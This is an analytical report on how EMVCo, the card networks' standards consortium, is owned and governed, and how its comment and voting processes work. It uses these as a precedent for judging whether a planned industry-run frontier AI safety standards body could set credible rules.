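# EMVCo and the governance of frontier AI safety standards: can an industry-owned consortium set credible rules?

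## Payment cards, standards bodies and frontier AI developers

EMVCo, a company owned by six payment card networks including Visa and Mastercard, writes the technical specifications for chip cards, contactless payment and online card security. These specifications set out how cards, shop terminals and payment software must behave to work together securely. According to EMVCo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 14.7 billion EMV chip cards were in circulation at the end of 2024, and 96% of in-person card transactions used the chip.

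EMVCo matters to AI governance because its owners also run the card networks where its specifications apply, and the leading AI developers have begun to plan something that looks similar. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body. The plan described in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* has no government oversight. How far the payments precedent supports such a plan depends on how card payments work, starting with who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong.

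### One card payment

Suppose a customer in the United States pays $60 for a pair of shoes with a debit card. The customer is the cardholder and the shop is the merchant. The customer's bank, which provided the card, is the issuer, and the bank that handles card payments for the shop is the acquirer. A card scheme (or card network), such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks and sets the rules both must follow.

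When the customer inserts the card, the shop's terminal reads it and sends a request to the acquirer, which forwards it over the scheme's network to the issuer. The issuer checks the account and approves or declines the payment (authorisation). Later the banks exchange records of their transactions and work out what each owes (clearing), and the money moves from the issuer to the acquirer and on to the shop (settlement). The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025) groups these steps as processing. Visa and Mastercard charge separately for processing and for taking part in their schemes.

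The shop receives less than the full $60 because its acquirer pays the issuer an interchange fee and both banks pay the network. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* puts 2023 interchange on US debit and prepaid cards at $34.12 billion and network fees at another $12.95 billion. Merchants have little room to refuse. More than 95% of transactions on UK-issued cards run over Visa's or Mastercard's systems, and the Payment Systems Regulator concluded that UK merchants have to accept both brands. One acquirer told the regulator that failing to offer them would bring "critical and existential losses". A scheme can therefore set terms for banks and shops that cannot realistically leave.

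Now suppose that a thief bought the shoes with a copy of the customer's card. Somebody is out $60. The issuer may refund the customer and bear the loss itself. It may instead reverse the payment, which leaves the shop with neither the shoes nor the money. Or the customer may never get the money back. Consumer law and the scheme's rules settle which of these happens. The Federal Reserve collects the results for debit and prepaid cards from US banks with more than $10 billion in assets:

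| Who absorbed the fraud loss | Share, 2011 | Share, 2023 | Loss per $10,000 spent, 2011 | Loss per $10,000 spent, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | $2.99 | $8.80 |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% | $4.66 | $4.99 |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% | about $0.14 | $3.84 |

The dollar columns are calculated by multiplying each group's share by the total loss, which rose from $7.80 to $17.63 per $10,000. Issuers lost about as much per dollar spent in 2023 as in 2011. Merchants lost almost three times as much, and cardholders' losses rose from almost nothing to nearly $4 per $10,000. Some of the rise probably comes from the growth of online shopping, where a card's chip offers no protection.

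The card schemes, which own the standards body, have no row in the table because the other three groups bear the whole loss. Fraud affects the schemes only indirectly, since people who distrust cards will use them less.

### The problem EMVCo was founded to solve

For decades, payment cards stored their data on a magnetic stripe. That data is fixed, so a criminal who copies it once can write it onto a blank card and make purchases. A chip is a small computer that holds a secret key and can produce a new code for each purchase, which makes a record of an old purchase far less useful to a thief.

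In the 1990s, companies in several countries began putting chips in payment cards, each to suit domestic requirements. According to EMVCo, these national designs did not work across borders. A card's chip protected its holder at home, but terminals abroad could not use it, so only the magnetic stripe worked there. Cards remained vulnerable abroad because the countries lacked a common design, even though all of them had already adopted the better technology.

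No single bank could fix this, because a chip that works abroad is worth paying for only if foreign terminals can read it. Shops, in turn, have no reason to buy those terminals until enough customers carry the cards. The card networks created EMVCo in 1999 to write one design that everyone could follow, and EMVCo still gives its mission as the "worldwide interoperability of secure payment transactions".

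That mission combines two goals, interoperability and security. Interoperability needs little enforcement, because a terminal that departs from the common design fails to take payments and the shopkeeper notices the same day. A product with poor security, however, can work for years before anyone exploits it. A standards body can therefore succeed at making products work together without having shown that its security requirements are high enough.

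EMVCo has since expanded beyond the chip into contactless and mobile payment, QR codes and the authentication of online purchases. It is now considering specifications for payments made by AI agents, and in September it opened a draft framework to public comment (EMVCo, 2026). EMVCo says the framework covers cases where a consumer sets limits and may be absent when the agent pays.

### Specifications, standards, tests and mandates

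People use these four words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about EMVCo comes from running them together.

A specification is a technical document detailed enough to build from. A company that makes terminals can learn from the EMV chip specifications which messages its device must exchange with a card, and in what order and format. A standard, in the strict sense, is a document that a recognised body has approved for common use. One example is ISO/IEC 7816, the international standard for cards with contact chips, which the EMV chip specifications build on. In the looser sense, a standard is any specification an industry has settled on. EMVCo uses the word this way when it describes its aim of having its specifications adopted as an "inter-industry compatibility standard".

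Conformity assessment checks whether a product meets a specification, through testing, inspection or audit. A payment terminal maker, for example, sends its device to a laboratory, which runs set tests and compares the results with the specification. At the end of 2025, EMVCo recognised 78 such laboratories and counted 11,627 approved or evaluated products. A pass shows only that the product meets the specification, so an insecure product can correctly pass if the requirements are weak.

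EMVCo issues no mandates, which are rules that require someone to use a specification and carry consequences. It stresses that it sets no obligations for issuers, merchants or acquirers, and that the payment networks handle compliance independently. The networks publish their own requirements, which can vary between countries, and decide who bears the cost of fraud when one side has not upgraded. A terminal maker therefore deals with a voluntary specification from EMVCo and compulsory rules from EMVCo's owners. The two are formally separate, but the difference is small for a shop that needs to accept Visa.

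### Three kinds of standard-setter

EMVCo is a standards consortium, which means that a group of companies set it up and chose its rules, including who may vote. Members of a consortium know the technology and have money to spend on it, and a small group can agree quickly. Consortia can also invite outsiders to comment, as EMVCo does, but the founders decide how much those comments count, within the limits of competition law.

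An open consensus body, by contrast, lets anyone with a material interest take part and tries to prevent one group from dominating the vote. Under US policy, a "voluntary consensus standard" must come from a process with openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. Such a process is usually slower, and taking part is still expensive for a small firm or a charity.

A government regulator has legal authority that neither of these bodies has. For example, Congress required the Federal Reserve to write rules on US debit card interchange fees. The Federal Reserve did not need any bank's agreement to set the base cap for large issuers, which is 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, or 24 cents on the $60 pair of shoes. The same law requires it to publish cost data at least every two years, so outsiders can argue about whether the cap is right.

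Mixed forms also exist. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. Supervision gives the agency a say it would not have in an ordinary consortium.

### What an AI safety standard might contain

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify, but the category's boundary is harder to define because the frontier moves and there is no agreed way to measure it. The boundary could be based on the computing power used in training or on a model's performance on particular tests. Whoever sets it also decides which companies must bear the cost of complying.

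A technical safety standard for these companies would probably begin with tests before release. Evaluators might try to get a model to help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon, or check whether it evades human oversight. The standard would then set capability thresholds, which would require the developer to add safeguards or hold back the release once a model can do some specified dangerous thing. Without thresholds, a developer could run every required test, get alarming results and still release the model.

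The standard might also cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere and strip out its safeguards, so careful testing before release does little good if the weights are easy to copy. After release, developers would have to report serious incidents. The standard would also need to set qualifications for the people or firms that audit compliance.

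Much of this list already has support. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the industry's own planned standards would cover testing before release, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment and rules for carrying out laboratories' existing voluntary safety commitments. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank outside the industry, has called for common safety standards, testing before deployment and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*.

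Agreement on which topics a standard should cover still leaves much undecided, though. If companies must simply report serious incidents, each can decide what is serious and when to report it. Outsiders can check whether a company met a 72-hour deadline, provided that the standard also defines an incident. The trade publication PYMNTS compared AI standards with card standards in September 2026, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body for testing and auditing. *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that the AI industry can learn from how payment standards narrow broad questions of trust into technical requirements that somebody can test. It also notes that AI developers still disagree over who should evaluate models and how often.

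Compliance is harder to test for AI models than for payment terminals. A laboratory can send a terminal a known message and check whether the reply matches the specification. When an evaluator finds no dangerous ability in a model, the model may lack that ability, or the test may have been too poor to detect it.

### What "credible" means

Some standards are written by a body owned by the firms that must follow them. Here, such a standard counts as credible if it is strict enough for the harm, fair to outsiders, and verifiable by someone the firms do not control. The firms' sincerity cannot make it credible, because outsiders have no good way to observe that sincerity and it may not survive a change of management or a bad year.

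A standard's strictness has to be judged against all the harm at stake, including harm to people who had no vote on it. Merchants' fraud losses tripled, but a body that weighed only its owners' direct losses would have had little reason to respond. With frontier AI, the gap between the owners' losses and the total harm could be much wider, since the victims of a serious accident may never have used the product or dealt with the company.

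Fairness concerns the people who must follow a standard they did not write. In payments these include merchants, smaller networks and equipment makers. In AI they include rival developers, especially those that release their models' weights openly, and 李 reports worries that the planned body could become a barrier to entry for them. A strict standard can easily be unfair. For example, a rule that every developer must spend $100 million on testing before each release would drive out most competitors. Standard setters can also consult everyone affected and still adopt a requirement too weak to prevent anything.

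Verification requires a checker whose pay, access and future work do not depend on the goodwill of the firms it examines. Formal independence may not be enough, because the checker also needs evidence. The Payment Systems Regulator had statutory powers and spent more than two years examining Visa's and Mastercard's fees. It still could not reach a firm conclusion about how profitable the two companies were in the UK, because neither reports separate UK results and the datasets the regulator examined disagreed widely.

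## Who owns EMVCo and who decides

Six card networks own EMVCo in equal parts. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover are American, JCB is Japanese and UnionPay is Chinese. Their employees fill the governing board and write the specifications. Banks, merchants and equipment makers can join EMVCo's programmes, propose work and vote on finished drafts, but joining gives them no share in the company.

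### How the shares became equal

Europay, Mastercard and Visa, whose initials make up "EMV", founded EMVCo in February 1999. Europay merged with Mastercard in 2002. According to Finextra's *JCB acquires a one-third stake in EMVCo*, Mastercard and Visa then divided Europay's stake, which left two owners.

JCB, which had 51 million branded cards, became the third owner in 2004, when it took a third of the company from Mastercard's and Visa's holdings, leaving the three with equal shares. American Express acquired a quarter in 2009, again from all the existing owners (Finextra, *American Express acquires EMVCo stake*). In May 2013, EMVCo announced that UnionPay had an equal share. Discover acquired one-sixth that September (ATM Marketplace, *Discover Network joins EMVCo*, 2013).

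| New owner | Date | Owners afterwards | Share of each | Visa and Mastercard together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCB | 2004 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| American Express | 2009 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| UnionPay | May 2013 | 5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Discover | September 2013 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The last column is derived from the one before it. Visa and Mastercard owned all of EMVCo before JCB joined and now own a third between them. The split seems to have held since 2013. Maniff (2017), in *Competition and Coordination*, a briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, described control as divided equally among the same six networks. The June 2026 edition of EMVCo's leaflet *Why EMVCo?* still named all six.

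### The Board, the committee and the working groups

EMVCo is run by a Board of Managers with twelve members, two from each owner. An Executive Committee of more senior people from the same six companies gives the Board direction on long-term strategy. The committee dates from the years when Mastercard and Visa were the only owners. In late 2024, Mark Rigby of Visa and Junya Tanaka of JCB sat on both bodies.

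The Board assigns drafting to working groups and task forces, which numbered 20 at the end of 2025. Technical experts employed by the owners staff these groups, and some also manage the products that the specifications govern. EMVCo's *Organisation Structure* lists Tabitha Odom as head of strategy and product development for Visa's authentication products. She also chaired the EMVCo group responsible for 3-D Secure, the specification for authenticating online purchases. By the end of 2025 she chaired the Board, as Soumya Chakrabarty of JCB had a year earlier.

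People who build authentication products know where those products fail, and EMVCo would struggle to find that knowledge elsewhere. But a stricter requirement may delay or complicate a product that the same people have to deliver. EMVCo has few senior people of its own to offset this conflict of interest. Its director of technology and its director of engagement and operations are agents of a management consultancy, and the second of them previously held senior positions at both Mastercard and Visa.

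### Who can start work and who can stop it

The *Policy and Procedures* of EMVCo's Associates Programme (EMVCo, 2024) allows an owner or an Advisor to propose a new specification or a major revision. Advisors are outside organisations that the Board of Managers has admitted to a separate Board of Advisors. They gained the right to make these proposals only in 2021, according to EMVCo's *Engaging the Industry*. EMVCo considers whether a proposal falls within its scope and deserves its resources, then decides whether to proceed.

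If a project goes ahead, a working group writes the draft, and outsiders comment on it. Before the Advisors vote on release, EMVCo confirms that the final draft still matches the original goal. If the Advisors reject the draft, the Board can end the project or revise the text and ask them to vote again. If more than half of all eligible Advisors oppose the revised text in a later vote, the Board can still publish it, but only by unanimous consent. Any one of the six owners can therefore prevent the others from overriding the Advisors.

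Outsiders therefore have much more power to obstruct a specification than to obtain one. If merchants wanted a stricter check on online purchases and none of the card networks did, an Advisor could propose the work, but EMVCo could decline it. There would then be no draft to comment on and no vote to win. This matters greatly for a safety standard, because its most serious weakness may be a requirement that nobody drafted.

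### What equal ownership does

EMVCo says that no single member can control its direction, and the distribution of seats supports this. Visa has two of the twelve seats. The Merchants Payments Coalition, a group representing US retailers, describes EMVCo as controlled by Visa and Mastercard, but together they have only four seats. They may well carry more weight in discussions than JCB does, since so many more payments depend on them, but they cannot outvote the other four members.

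This protection makes it easier for competitors to rely on a common specification. If Visa owned EMVCo outright, it could write requirements that suited its chips or time revisions to fit its product launches. Discover would then have good reason to commission a separate design, and shops would again have to support several. Maniff similarly argues that a different standard and timetable for each network would have confused merchants and consumers during the United States' move to chip cards.

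However, equal ownership is probably not essential for adoption. JCB began installing EMV-compliant equipment in 2001 but owned no part of EMVCo until 2004, when it gained a say in how the specifications would change. Domestic networks around the world have also built products on the specifications without owning a share.

Splitting the votes six ways protects each card network from the other five, but it doesn't protect outsiders from an interest all six share. All six want people to use cards often and without delay. A security check that slowed payments at the till might save merchants money on fraud but reduce the number of transactions on every network, so all six would have the same reason to hesitate over it.

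EMVCo's owners differ in their exposure to fraud losses. American Express and Discover issue cards to their own customers, so they bear some of these losses as issuers. But merchants and cardholders have no seat on the Board of Managers. Equal shares in an AI standards body could stop Google from dictating terms to OpenAI and Anthropic, but they would likewise give no say to a hospital that suffered a cyberattack carried out with one of those companies' models.

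### The case for leaving it to the card networks

Thad Peterson, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, has defended the card networks' ownership of EMVCo. In a quotation that EMVCo uses in its promotional material, he says this ownership makes sense because the card companies intend to protect the issuers, processors and merchants that use their networks. "I'm not clear on who else should be responsible" for the security of the networks' products, he adds. In January 2020 he told American Banker that it is logical for networks to write standards for their own products and illogical for them to write standards for other organisations. He also pointed out that networks handle millions of transactions a day, so any change to their processes must not slow them down.

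The practical part of this argument is strong. A security rule that seems sensible in theory can fail when it is applied to millions of terminals, and the networks are well placed to foresee such failures.

Peterson's claim about whose products these are is weaker. EMVCo develops its specifications for all industry participants and advertises that domestic networks have adopted them, so the networks that own it are already doing what Peterson calls illogical. Merchants also pay for terminals that must follow the specifications. The argument gives a good reason to include the networks, but it does not explain why only they should have seats on the governing board.

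In 2016, US Senator Dick Durbin wrote that EMVCo appeared to be "run by the big card networks for the big card networks" and urged it to include other stakeholders in its governance (Senator Durbin's office, 2016). EMVCo had already told him that merchants could serve as advisers and that card networks made up the Executive Committee (Star Tribune's *Sen. Durbin blasts credit card group for botched rollout*). Five years later, EMVCo gave its Advisors a vote on the release of specifications, but the networks kept the shares and the Board seats. Maniff thought that including a wider range of stakeholders in governing such ventures might prevent the perception of improper conduct, though she doubted it would solve every problem.

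### UnionPay and the merchants' letter

In February 2023 the Merchants Payments Coalition objected to EMVCo's ownership on different grounds. It wrote to the House Financial Services Committee that UnionPay's place in EMVCo gave the Chinese government a role in security standards that affect every US business and consumer. In the same letter, the coalition made this complaint about the PCI Security Standards Council, a related body that writes standards for protecting payment account data.

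Vixio's *Merchants Ask US Congress To Oust UnionPay From EMVCo, PCI* (2023) presented the letter as a demand for UnionPay's removal. In its own account, *Merchants Tell Congress Credit Card Competition Act Would Block National Security Threat* (2023), the Merchants Payments Coalition instead urges Congress to pass a bill that would make the largest US banks enable a second network on their credit cards, besides Visa or Mastercard, and would bar UnionPay from being that network. The bill would keep UnionPay out of US card processing, but the coalition does not say that it would end UnionPay's ownership of EMVCo. The coalition estimates that the bill would save merchants and their customers $11 billion a year, so the merchants had a large financial interest in it, even if they were sincerely worried about China.

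The concern about state influence has some basis. Members of the Senate Banking Committee described UnionPay in 2023 as state-owned and noted that it had become the world's largest payment network by total volume in 2022. A government that can direct one of the owners might learn about planned security changes early or try to delay them. UnionPay could not impose a weak specification with two of twelve seats, but it could block decisions that require the Board to be unanimous. The final specifications are also public, so anyone can search them for a deliberate flaw. The Merchants Payments Coalition wrote to the Senate again in November 2023 and called UnionPay's role "dangerous and wrong" (*Preventing China from Infiltrating U.S. Payments*, 2023). Neither that letter nor the February statement identified a specification that UnionPay had weakened.

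EMVCo replied that the involvement of the whole industry, from networks to merchants, spreads responsibility for secure payments. Clete Willems, a former trade official in the Trump White House, gave Congress a more specific reason to keep Chinese companies in such bodies. He said global participation helps keep payments secure and presses Chinese companies to adopt global standards. His argument fits the problem EMVCo was founded to solve. UnionPay says more than 80% of US merchants accept its cards, which is largely due to its partnership with Discover. If UnionPay left and adopted its own design, American shops would have to support that design or lose customers who pay with UnionPay cards.

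UnionPay has kept its share. The dispute showed that outsiders have little influence over who owns EMVCo. Even Advisors vote only on specifications, and merchants who objected to an owner had to take the matter to Congress. An AI standards body that admitted Chinese developers would invite the same complaint, but if it excluded them, it would have no direct say over some of the most capable models.

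### Capital One's purchase of Discover

The second test came in May 2025, when Capital One, a large US bank, bought Discover for $35.3 billion. Chmiel (2025), in *Discover Network Joins Capital One in Completed $35.3 Billion Merger*, reported that the deal made Capital One the largest US credit card issuer by loan volume. Capital One listed approvals from banking regulators and both companies' stockholders.

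Discover appears to have kept its place in EMVCo after Capital One bought it. More than a year after the purchase, EMVCo still counted Discover among its six owners and gave each owner two Board seats. But the head of the Discover network joined Capital One's Executive Committee when the deal closed, so a bank now controls one-sixth of EMVCo through its subsidiary.

When Mastercard merged with Europay, it already owned part of EMVCo and would have held two founders' stakes, but Visa took part of Europay's. Capital One, by contrast, owned no other network when it bought Discover, so the purchase did not change the balance among EMVCo's six owners.

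Capital One's purchase of Discover changed whose interests one of the six owners represents. Discover already issued cards, but Capital One issues them on a much larger scale and has more to lose from fraud. Capital One began moving its main cards onto Discover's network in March 2026, according to *Capital One Starts Migrating Core Cards to Discover Network* (Nawrocki, 2026). Discover's two representatives may now have more reason to favour strict security, but they also work for a company that competes with every other card-issuing bank. Rival banks that want to influence the same specifications have to apply to the Board of Managers for a place among the Advisors.

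## How outsiders comment and vote on EMVCo's drafts

A bank can join EMVCo as an Associate for $27,500 a year, which lets it see drafts early, attend technical meetings and comment on the text. It must be an Associate before it can become an Advisor, and Advisors also vote on whether EMVCo releases a major specification. People who pay nothing normally get one chance to read and comment on a major specification, near the end of the process. The rules for each group are in version 6.1 of EMVCo's *Policy and Procedures*, dated August 2024.

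### What it costs to take part

| Participant | Fee per year | What the participant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Associate (standard) | $27,500 | Comment on early drafts, attend technical meetings, apply to become an Advisor |
| Associate (merchant or industry group) | $15,000 | The same, but with at most two people at a technical workshop |
| Subscriber (company) | $2,750 | Read and comment on some drafts, send EMVCo technical questions |
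| Subscriber (individual) | $850 | The same, but without sharing drafts with colleagues who have no subscription |
| Member of the public | Nothing | Comment on a major specification near the end of the process |

At the end of 2025, EMVCo had 77 Associates and 301 Subscribers. Four years earlier, it had 89 Associates and 416 Subscribers (EMVCo, 2022), so the number of Associates has fallen by 13% and Subscribers by 28%. Higher fees probably don't explain the decline, because EMVCo listed the same fees in its 2021 rules.

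The Associates include many of the largest companies in payments. In 2022, Payments Dive found that they included the payment processors FIS, Adyen and Fiserv, along with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the retailer Target. A $15,000 fee is minor for Target but large for a small shop. Merchants lost an average of $8.80 to fraud per $10,000 of US debit spending in 2023, so a shop would need about $17 million a year in debit card sales before its expected fraud losses matched the fee. It makes more sense for small shops to join a trade association that represents them. If the association becomes an Advisor, it has one vote, as Amazon would, even if it represents thousands of shops.

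Attending the meetings costs more because Associates pay for their own travel. In 2025, the Advisors met in Athens and Charleston, and the technical meetings were in Bangkok and Vienna. EMVCo offers remote attendance where it considers this feasible.

The fees give outsiders little financial leverage over EMVCo, because the card networks that own it could easily afford to continue if the merchants left in protest. Even if every Associate had paid the standard rate in 2025 and every Subscriber the company rate, the total would have been less than $3 million. EMVCo says the fees recover only part of the cost of running the two programmes. When it introduced the Associates Programme in 2010, its owners expected to keep providing most of EMVCo's money and staff, according to Finextra's *EMVCo seeks to broaden membership*.

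### From a proposal to a finished draft

Once EMVCo has accepted a proposal from an owner or an Advisor, outsiders have several guaranteed chances to influence it. EMVCo first holds a business discussion for the Advisors, while the aims of the work are still open. It must also hold at least one technical discussion for the Associates, to which it may invite Subscribers with relevant knowledge. For both, EMVCo sends out material at least a week ahead, accepts further questions for at least a week afterwards, and answers them in writing.

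EMVCo then gives the Associates a draft and at least two weeks to comment on it. Before issuing the next draft, it sends them a disposition of comments, a document listing each comment and what EMVCo did with it. EMVCo must give a reason for rejecting any comment.

Suppose a retailer asks for terminals to give up on an unresponsive card sooner because queues are building up at its tills. EMVCo refuses, explaining in writing that older cards need the extra time. Without that explanation, the retailer would know only that EMVCo had refused. Every Associate can read the explanation, including companies that make the older cards and know how fast they are, so if it is wrong, someone could point this out before the next draft.

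Associates can ask EMVCo to withhold their names or to leave a comment out of the document. A terminal maker that depends on Visa's goodwill may comment more freely if Visa's competitors and customers cannot see who is complaining, although EMVCo still knows. When EMVCo leaves a comment out, other Associates cannot judge whether EMVCo answered it well.

After this stage, EMVCo opens a final draft for comment by Associates, Subscribers and the public for at least a month. It handles these comments in the same way, updates the draft and sends it to the Advisors for a vote. EMVCo's rules also commit it to publishing a disposition of comments, so people outside the two programmes should be able to read its reasons. But the rules provide no appeal to anyone outside EMVCo, whose working groups wrote the draft.

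EMVCo sometimes consults for longer than it has to. In 2022, it published a draft for a contactless "kernel", the software that handles contactless payments in a terminal. About 20 different kernels were in use, and EMVCo wanted to reduce the cost of supporting them. It hired two research firms to study whether the idea was feasible, gave Associates February and March to review the draft, and then took public comments until 20 June. The draft was 312 pages long, so with only the minimum two weeks, an Associate would have had to read 31 pages every working day. EMVCo also held two rounds of public review for its document on paying at electric vehicle chargers, according to The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire*.

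### Drafts that only paying participants can read

On 3 June 2026, EMVCo posted the first draft of version 2.4 of 3-D Secure, its specification for authenticating online purchases, and asked for comments by 1 July. It restricted the draft to Subscribers and Associates, so a shopkeeper had to pay at least $850 to read it.

Some companies had been involved for longer. EMVCo had scheduled the third in a series of 3-D Secure sessions for 15 April in Singapore (EMVCo's newsletter for the first quarter). Only companies it invites can attend these sessions.

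EMVCo had several other drafts out for comment that summer, with different restrictions:

| Draft | Who could read it | Comments closed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Payment Credential, a digital proof used to authenticate card payments | Everyone, after two rounds of review by Associates | 23 July |
| 3-D Secure version 2.4 | Associates and Subscribers | 1 July |
| Requirements for biometric payment cards | Associates and Subscribers | 31 August |
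| Bulletin 329, on encryption keys in chip cards | Associates | 30 June |
| Bulletin 331, on detecting relay fraud | Associates | 26 June |

EMVCo's rules provide for a public review before the Advisors vote on a major revision. If EMVCo treats version 2.4 of 3-D Secure as a major revision, merchants who haven't paid will see a later draft. By then, the paying participants will have discussed the basic design, and a newcomer who objects to it will be asking EMVCo to undo months of work. An Associate could have raised the same objection when the design was still easy to change. The public saw the draft of the Digital Payment Credential only after its second Associate review, which ran from 8 to 22 May, the shortest period the rules allow (EMVCo's list of specifications from late May). Associates also reviewed the framework for payments by AI agents before EMVCo opened it to the public, according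 to City AM.

The $850 Subscriber fee is more likely to deter small shops, consumer groups and independent security researchers, who might have found mistakes in early drafts, than to deter criminals. Anyone can become a Subscriber without an application, and a fraudster could easily afford the fee. There are still reasonable arguments for keeping early drafts private, because they contain mistakes and a half-finished security requirement might show criminals where to look.

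The public may never see drafts of smaller changes. Only Associates could read Bulletin 329 while EMVCo was taking comments, and everyone else had to wait for the final version, published on 17 August, according to EMVCo's *EMV® Specifications & Associated Bulletins*. Limiting access to drafts is sensible for corrections and clarifications, but Bulletin 331 concerns a defence against relay fraud, in which criminals pass messages between a victim's card and a terminal somewhere else. The rules guarantee public review only for new specifications and "major" revisions, and they contain no test of what counts as major, so EMVCo decides.

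EMVCo also restricts access to some of its replies to comments, despite promising a public disposition of comments for each major specification. In October 2025, it listed a disposition for version 1.5 of Secure Remote Commerce, its specification for online checkout, as accessible only to Associates. The previous month, it had been taking comments from Subscribers on a draft from the same set of specifications. If the disposition covered that draft, Subscribers who had paid to comment could not read the replies.

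### A vote with 60 Advisors

To vote, an EMVCo Advisor must have paid its fees and been an Associate for at least five months. The waiting period makes it harder for a company to recruit allies just before a vote. Each organisation has one vote and normally two weeks to cast it. An Advisor can vote yes, vote no or abstain, but must give reasons for voting no.

In the first vote, 20 of the 60 eligible Advisors vote yes, 25 vote no, 5 abstain and 10 do not respond. EMVCo needs half of them to take part, counting abstentions, and 50 have. It then excludes the abstentions and requires a majority of the remaining 45 votes. The specification fails because it needed 23 yes votes.

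The Board of Managers, on which only the six owners sit, can now end the project or revise the text and hold another vote. Supporters no longer need a majority in that second vote, because the revised text fails only if more than half of all eligible Advisors (31 of the 60) oppose it.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstain | No response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 25 | 5 | 10 | Release fails |
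| Second, nobody changes their mind | 20 | 25 | 5 | 10 | Specification goes forward |
| Second, with more opposition | 14 | 31 | 5 | 10 | Board can end the project, revise again or publish by unanimous consent |

Blocking the revised draft takes 31 votes against it, no matter how many Advisors vote. The 25 Advisors who stopped the first draft therefore cannot stop this one on their own, and the specification would go forward even with 25 votes against it and none in favour. Advisors who abstain or forget to vote now help the supporters. If 50 Advisors vote again, 62% of them must vote no to block the text.

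The rules do not set a minimum for how much the Board must change a draft before the second vote, so it could alter a few sentences and take advantage of the lower threshold. Doing this often would anger the companies whose expertise EMVCo relies on.

One argument for making the second vote easier to pass is that Advisors should not be able to hold up a specification that fixes a serious weakness. A new security requirement may force terminal makers to redesign products, and some Advisors might vote against any version of it to put off the expense. But the Board can already overcome this obstruction by unanimous consent, so the reversed burden matters most when the owners are divided. In the example, it lets EMVCo publish the specification despite 25 objections, even if the six owners disagree with one another.

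Low turnout can also weaken the first vote. If fewer than 30 Advisors take part, EMVCo encourages the rest to vote and extends the deadline by at least two weeks. If turnout is still too low, EMVCo counts the votes it has, so three Advisors could approve a specification over the objections of two.

### What the public learns about a vote

If the Board overrides the Advisors, it must record their reasons for opposing the specification and explain why the industry needs it anyway. EMVCo gives this explanation and the vote count to the Advisors, who must keep information about the vote confidential. A merchant outside the group could buy terminals built to the new specification without knowing that most Advisors had opposed it.

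EMVCo announces the Advisors' approvals. In 2021, the Advisors approved version 2.3 of 3-D Secure (Help Net Security's *EMV 3DS 2.3 enhances security and fraud prevention across e-commerce channels*) and a new form of cryptography for chip cards (Global Security Mag's *EMV® Chip Specifications To Support Elliptic Curve Cryptography*). More recently, they approved the document on electric vehicle charging. These announcements are weak evidence of the Advisors' power, because they would look much the same whether the Advisors had forced large improvements to each draft or approved everything put in front of them. The best evidence of real power would be a draft that the Advisors rejected, but EMVCo has no duty to disclose one.

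Confidentiality may make some Advisors more willing to vote no. A processor that makes its money from Visa and Mastercard transactions might not want to oppose the two companies in public. But EMVCo could keep individual votes confidential and still publish the totals, along with the reasons for any override.

### How outsiders gained these rights

EMVCo has had a Board of Advisors since it was founded in 1999. EMVCo's timeline describes the board's original members as issuers and acquiring banks. A later account by Matt Crothers, who led EMVCo's work on industry engagement and became chair of its Board of Managers in 2026, adds technology vendors (EMVCo), but neither account mentions merchants.

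In 2009, EMVCo introduced the Subscriber Programme, which gave individual subscribers access to drafts and advance notice of changes. In March 2010, it added the Associates Programme and a subscription that a whole company could share. The Global Treasurer's *EMVCo Introduces New Participation Opportunities* (2010) describes two types of Associate, whose terms favoured the financial industry. Issuers, acquirers and payment networks could become Business Associates for $12,500 a year, which included a seat on the Board of Advisors. A merchant had to become a Technical Associate for $25,000 and then win one of six seats on the board, which all the Technical Associates filled by annual election, with one seat for each of six market sectors.

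After years of pressure from US merchants, EMVCo merged the two types of Associate on 1 January 2020 and opened the Board of Advisors to any Associate with "an ongoing commitment to EMV deployment and interoperability", as CUInsight's *EMVCo enhances industry engagement programme* (2019) reported. It also created the separate categories for merchants and industry groups. This made it much easier for a merchant to become an Advisor, but the current rules no longer reserve any seats by sector, so merchants have no guaranteed share of the votes.

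The Advisors gained their vote on 1 September 2021, when EMVCo also made the discussions and comment periods a formal part of its process. Until then, EMVCo had more discretion over public consultation. In 2018, for example, it gave the public 45 days to comment on an early draft of Secure Remote Commerce (Finextra's *EMVCo seeks public comment on draft Secure Remote Commerce spec*).

The Advisors got a vote 22 years after EMVCo was founded. By then, 10.8 billion chip cards were in circulation and 88.5% of in-person card transactions used the chip. The Advisors can vote on major changes to the chip's design, but outsiders had no vote on the original. A merchant that disliked a basic feature of the design in 2021 would have had to propose a revision, persuade EMVCo to accept the work and then convince an industry that had already paid for billions of cards.

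### Who controls the electorate

The owners decide who can vote. An Associate needs the approval of the Board of Managers to become an Advisor, and EMVCo reserves the right to revoke seats. It can also change the fees, the eligibility requirements and every other aspect of the Board of Advisors "at EMVCo's sole discretion". The Board of Managers may never have used these powers against a critic, but an Advisor considering leading a campaign against a draft has to take into account that the people it would oppose can remove it.

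Abolishing the vote would probably hurt EMVCo, which advertises it as a benefit of becoming an Associate. It would also strengthen the complaint that the card networks run EMVCo for themselves. The owners therefore have a reason to keep the vote, but the Advisors have no right to insist on it.

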